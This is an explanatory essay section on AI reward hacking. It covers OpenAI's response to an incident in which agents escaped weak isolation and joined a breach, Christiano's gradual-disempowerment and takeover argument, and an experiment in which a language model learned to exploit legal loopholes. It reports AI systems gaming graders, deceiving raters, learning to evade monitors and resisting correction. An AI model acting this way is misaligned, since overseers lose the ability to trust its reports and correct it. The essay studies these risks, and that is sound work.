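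These explanations are compatible. An agent with an impossible task may have looked for a way out because training had rewarded this, succeeded because the barriers were weak, and then drawn in other agents that would never have started on their own. OpenAI could measure each cause's contribution by repeating the evaluation separately with proper isolation, without the impossible tasks, without any way for agents to communicate, and with versions of the model from earlier in training.

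### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it patches the vast majority of the reward hacks it observes. This supports the sceptic's premise that developers fix exploits, but the exploits behind the July attack had been rewarded for weeks before anyone went back to look for them.

Most of the measures OpenAI announced in August concern security. It has restricted its research systems' internet access and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation. OpenAI says the new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July.

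The company also said it is adding what it calls alignment reward models to more of its reinforcement learning, so that unsafe conduct lowers an agent's reward even when the agent completes the task. It plans to train models to be more honest about what they have done, reduce how much it rewards behaviour that exploits weak graders, and prepare agents for messages from unverified sources. It will also set severity thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run.

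Coded checks had failed because they measured only results, so OpenAI's answer is to add alignment reward models that judge conduct. If these work, copying the hidden software would get a lower reward than an honest attempt. But the model being trained may learn which kinds of misconduct an alignment reward model fails to detect, instead of learning to behave well. Mazeika told IT Brew that training may already be teaching models to evade the systems that monitor them.

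By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests, at 0.8%. The new rewards may have stopped the reward hacking, but METR had said in June that a low rate might worry it more, since a model that has learned to avoid detection would also get a low score. OpenAI can distinguish between these explanations better than Gray Swan can, because it can check whether its models also stopped cheating in tasks that its alignment reward models never scored.

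## How undetected exploits could add up across a society

Hugging Face could discover the attack on its servers because intruders leave traces, but an exploit that only makes a published figure look better leaves far fewer. If thousands of AI systems used such exploits in policing, finance and government, the damage could build up even if no system was scheming and no single disaster occurred.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, described how this might happen. Part of his post concerns systems that seek influence, much like Alex in Cotra's scenario, but he also describes a slower failure that requires only systems that pursue the measures people give them.

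### Christiano's argument

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano builds on this difference, and his argument has five premises:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure and badly for goals that are not.
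2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can try far more strategies than people can.
3. Companies and governments will give AI systems measurable substitutes for what they really want, and will let those systems make more and more decisions.
4. With enough optimisation, the substitutes will come apart from what people want.
5. By then, people will no longer be able to take control back.

Reward models, profit figures and crime counts are such substitutes. The fourth premise extends over-optimisation from a single model to a whole society.

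A hypothetical city has 1,000 burglaries a year, of which victims report 800. The council puts an AI system in charge of patrols and the crime-reporting website, and judges it by the number of reported burglaries. The system tries different versions of the website and keeps one with a long form that many victims abandon. The next year there are 1,100 burglaries, and victims report 550. Reported burglaries have fallen by 31% while actual burglaries have risen by 10%, and the council rates the system highly. This is rater deception, with the council as the rater, even if the system did not intend it.

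Christiano expects people to fix such problems for a while by improving the measures and restricting what systems may do. Eventually, he argues, this work becomes too complicated for people, so they hand it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer. He did not think this was the most likely future, and said in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

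### Whether institutions would correct the measures

People have long used bad measures and have often corrected them. When the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to work out an ideal diet for himself, the answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he relied on common sense instead.

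*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime. Because its figures affected officers' pay and promotion, officers recorded fewer crimes. One year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. If both figures have the same starting point, two-thirds of the crimes that would previously have been recorded were missing. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are rough, but they suggest that a bad measure can seriously distort the record before anyone exposes it.

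The truth came out partly because officers could explain what they had done. Clarke worries that similar tampering by AI systems would be harder to catch, because their workings are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI systems are easier to inspect than human brains. He thought an institution might remain about as easy to understand as before if AI systems replaced individual workers. Another commenter pointed out that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post.

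Carl Shulman, another commenter on Christiano's post, doubted that a partly corrected world could last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better systems and undo earlier damage. If they had already lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the slow stage might last only about a year before a takeover, because he expected AI progress to be very fast by then. A stage that short would leave less time both for exploits to add up and for people to correct them.

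### When correction would fail

Correction can come too late even when people know what is wrong. Clarke gives the example of climate change, where companies profit from burning fossil fuels now and the damage comes later. AI could make such delays more harmful by speeding up everything else. If society changed ten times as fast, a law that took five years to amend would stay in force through as much change as now happens in fifty years. Clarke points out that speed could also help, since people respond more readily to damage they can see happening.

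Extra checks do little good if they share a blind spot. Suppose five auditors examine a bank, and each has a 20% chance of missing an exploit. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five rely on the same AI model to read the accounts, that chance could be as high as 20%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* says that a system trained on an AI judge's verdicts inherits that judge's blind spots. The bank's own AI system might therefore have learned to make the errors that the auditors' model overlooks.

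Dependence on a system can make a known problem too disruptive to fix. Clarke compares this to learning that electricity will harm us in the long run. People would look for ways to modify the network but would be unlikely to switch it off. If AI systems did most medical and legal work, universities might close their medical and law schools. In a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which very few people understand the most important fields. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes because almost everyone active in the world, by which he meant mostly AI systems, would oppose it.

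Such opposition can arise without a plan to take power. In one of Clarke's examples, an AI police service tries to minimise complaints by the end of each day, and gives better protection to people who don't complain. A system that looks only a day ahead has no reason to seize power, but it still suppresses the information people need to correct it.

Clarke also looks for historical precedents but does not regard them as decisive. Farming may have made early farmers less healthy, but their communities grew too large to feed by returning to hunting and gathering. In New Zealand, Māori tribes traded land for guns because tribes without guns were devastated in war, and by 1872 the British had much of the influence over the country's future. Farming is the closer parallel to systems that only pursue their measures, because the British had their own aims.

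The argument also assumes that nothing interrupts the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue while people lose influence. Governments might halt deployment once the trouble became serious enough. Christiano answers that countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily, which is plausible if only a few slow down.

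### An experiment with loopholes in social rules

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems to test whether reinforcement learning leads a model to exploit rules that govern people. They based 32 on real rules that had contained loopholes, and removed the amendments that later closed those loopholes. They planted loopholes in another 20, and moved the planted loopholes to invented worlds for the last 20.

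In one of the real cases, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on a flight and 50 points for arriving. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had the rules and the scoring, but nobody told it to look for loopholes. One of its plans recommended taking only hand luggage and buying "hidden-city" tickets, where a passenger books a cheaper flight that continues beyond her real destination and gets off at the stopover. This plan matched nine of the ten amendments that had closed loopholes in the airline's rules.

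The policy wrote six plans in each of ten rounds. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, worked out what actions a plan involved, simulated the outcome and calculated the score. A plan that broke a rule earned nothing. Any other plan earned

$$R = \eta + q$$

where $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to the plan's rank in its round, and $\eta$ is 1 if the plan beat the best previous score and 0.5 if it did not. After each round, the simulation turned every successful exploit into a new rule against it and added the rule to the policy's prompt.

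The table compares reinforcement learning with three methods that used the same number of plans but did not train the model. The second column shows precision, the share of discovered strategies that matched a known loophole.

| Method | Real loopholes found | Precision on real rules | Planted loopholes found | Found in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
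| Writing all 60 plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompting again with each new rule | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Training helped most on the real rules, but the untrained model had already found more than half of those loopholes. The model did better without training in the invented worlds. Qwen3 may also have read about the real loopholes, in which case it was partly remembering them. Some of what it learned in training did carry over. The best version trained on real rules beat policies trained directly on the planted and invented cases by more than 15 percentage points, although picking the best version inflates this margin.

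Most of the strategies were not very harmful. Gemini rated their severity from 1 to 4, based partly on whether a strategy brought a one-off private gain or undermined the purpose of the rule, and the mean on the real rules was 1.9. But the usual defences did little to stop the search. When penalties were 20 times larger, the policy took longer to find its first loophole but found almost as many. A KL penalty made little difference in the three cases where Liu and colleagues tried it. When they asked the policy to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% as exploitative.

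The study's main weakness is its simulation, which Liu and colleagues checked in two ways. Human annotators accepted about 90% of its interpretations of the plans, and the policy could barely predict which of two plans the simulation would score higher, so the policy was probably not just exploiting Gemini's scoring biases. Neither check shows that a real airline or court would respond as the simulation did. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage.

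Closing each loophole also pushed the policy towards new ones. In ordinary training, a policy can keep repeating a trick that earns reward. Here a repeated trick earned nothing, so the number of different loopholes partly reflects the experiment's design. This pressure alone was not enough, since the untrained model found the fewest real loopholes when the researchers prompted it with each new rule. The process resembles real life, in which lawmakers close one loophole and companies look for another, though lawmakers take much longer. In the case based on US drug patents, the policy's early discoveries matched a loophole that Congress closed in 2003 and another that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013.

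Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds in five of the real cases. The total number of loopholes kept rising, but in four of the cases no plan passed the checks in the final round. Many later plans kept the same exploit in more compliant wording, so the correction may have been less successful than that result suggests.

The airline case also differs from reward-model hacking in who loses. The traveller wanted a cheap flight and got one, so the reward matched her goal, and it was the airline that lost money. A company whose AI system finds loopholes for its customers therefore has little commercial reason to stop the system from doing so.

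### When many costly failures become a dangerous one

If an AI system saved ten million passengers $80 each through hidden-city tickets, airlines would lose $800 million. They would see the loss and change their fares or rules, so the failure would be costly but not dangerous, despite its size. The table applies the four questions about severity, detection, reversal and intent to Christiano's scenario.

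| | One exploit | Many exploits that people can still correct | Many exploits after correction has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | Usually small | Large in total, and serious for some people | People lose influence over their society |
| Does anyone notice? | Often | Some do, but published figures look good | Many may suspect, but they have no reliable figures |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes | Yes, at a growing cost | No |
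| Does the system work to cause it? | It pursues its measure | It pursues its measure | It pursues its measure, and may resist correction |

A failure can be dangerous even while developers can still correct it, because small risks can add up across many people. If an exploit in hospital software raised each patient's risk of death by 1 in 50,000, it would cause about 400 deaths among 20 million patients, none of which would look unusual on its own.

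A society can also cross the line when exploits weaken its ability to correct them. Let $N$ be the number of uncorrected exploits and $n$ the number of new ones each year. Suppose people fix a share $c$ of them each year when reports are accurate, and this share falls steadily to zero as $N$ approaches some level $M$, because the exploits distort the reports. The yearly change is then

$$\Delta N = n - cN\left(1 - \frac{N}{M}\right)$$

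People can fix at most $cM/4$ exploits a year, which is 1,250 when $c = 0.5$ and $M = 10{,}000$. If 1,000 new exploits appear each year, the number of unfixed exploits settles at about 2,800. If 1,300 appear, the number keeps growing. Growth would slow to about 50 a year around 5,000, and going from 4,000 to 6,000 would take some 30 years, so the number would look almost stable long after new exploits had begun to outpace fixes.

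The figures are invented, and real institutions could respond by hiring more investigators. But the example shows why the threshold depends on whether people can fix exploits as fast as new ones appear, rather than on a fixed number of exploits. Whether they can keep up depends on how accurate their information is.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so a temporary loss of influence would not be an irreversible failure. It adds that dependence on AI need not lead to permanent disempowerment. It is also unclear how bad permanent disempowerment would be. Clarke considers outcomes ranging from humans slowly dying out to people living much better lives than today's without full control of their future.

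*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much they spend without supervision, and how complex legislation has become. These figures would measure how much people had handed over, but not whether they could still find and fix mistakes. Auditors could test that more directly by planting errors in records and counting how many of the errors people find without help from the AI systems they are checking.
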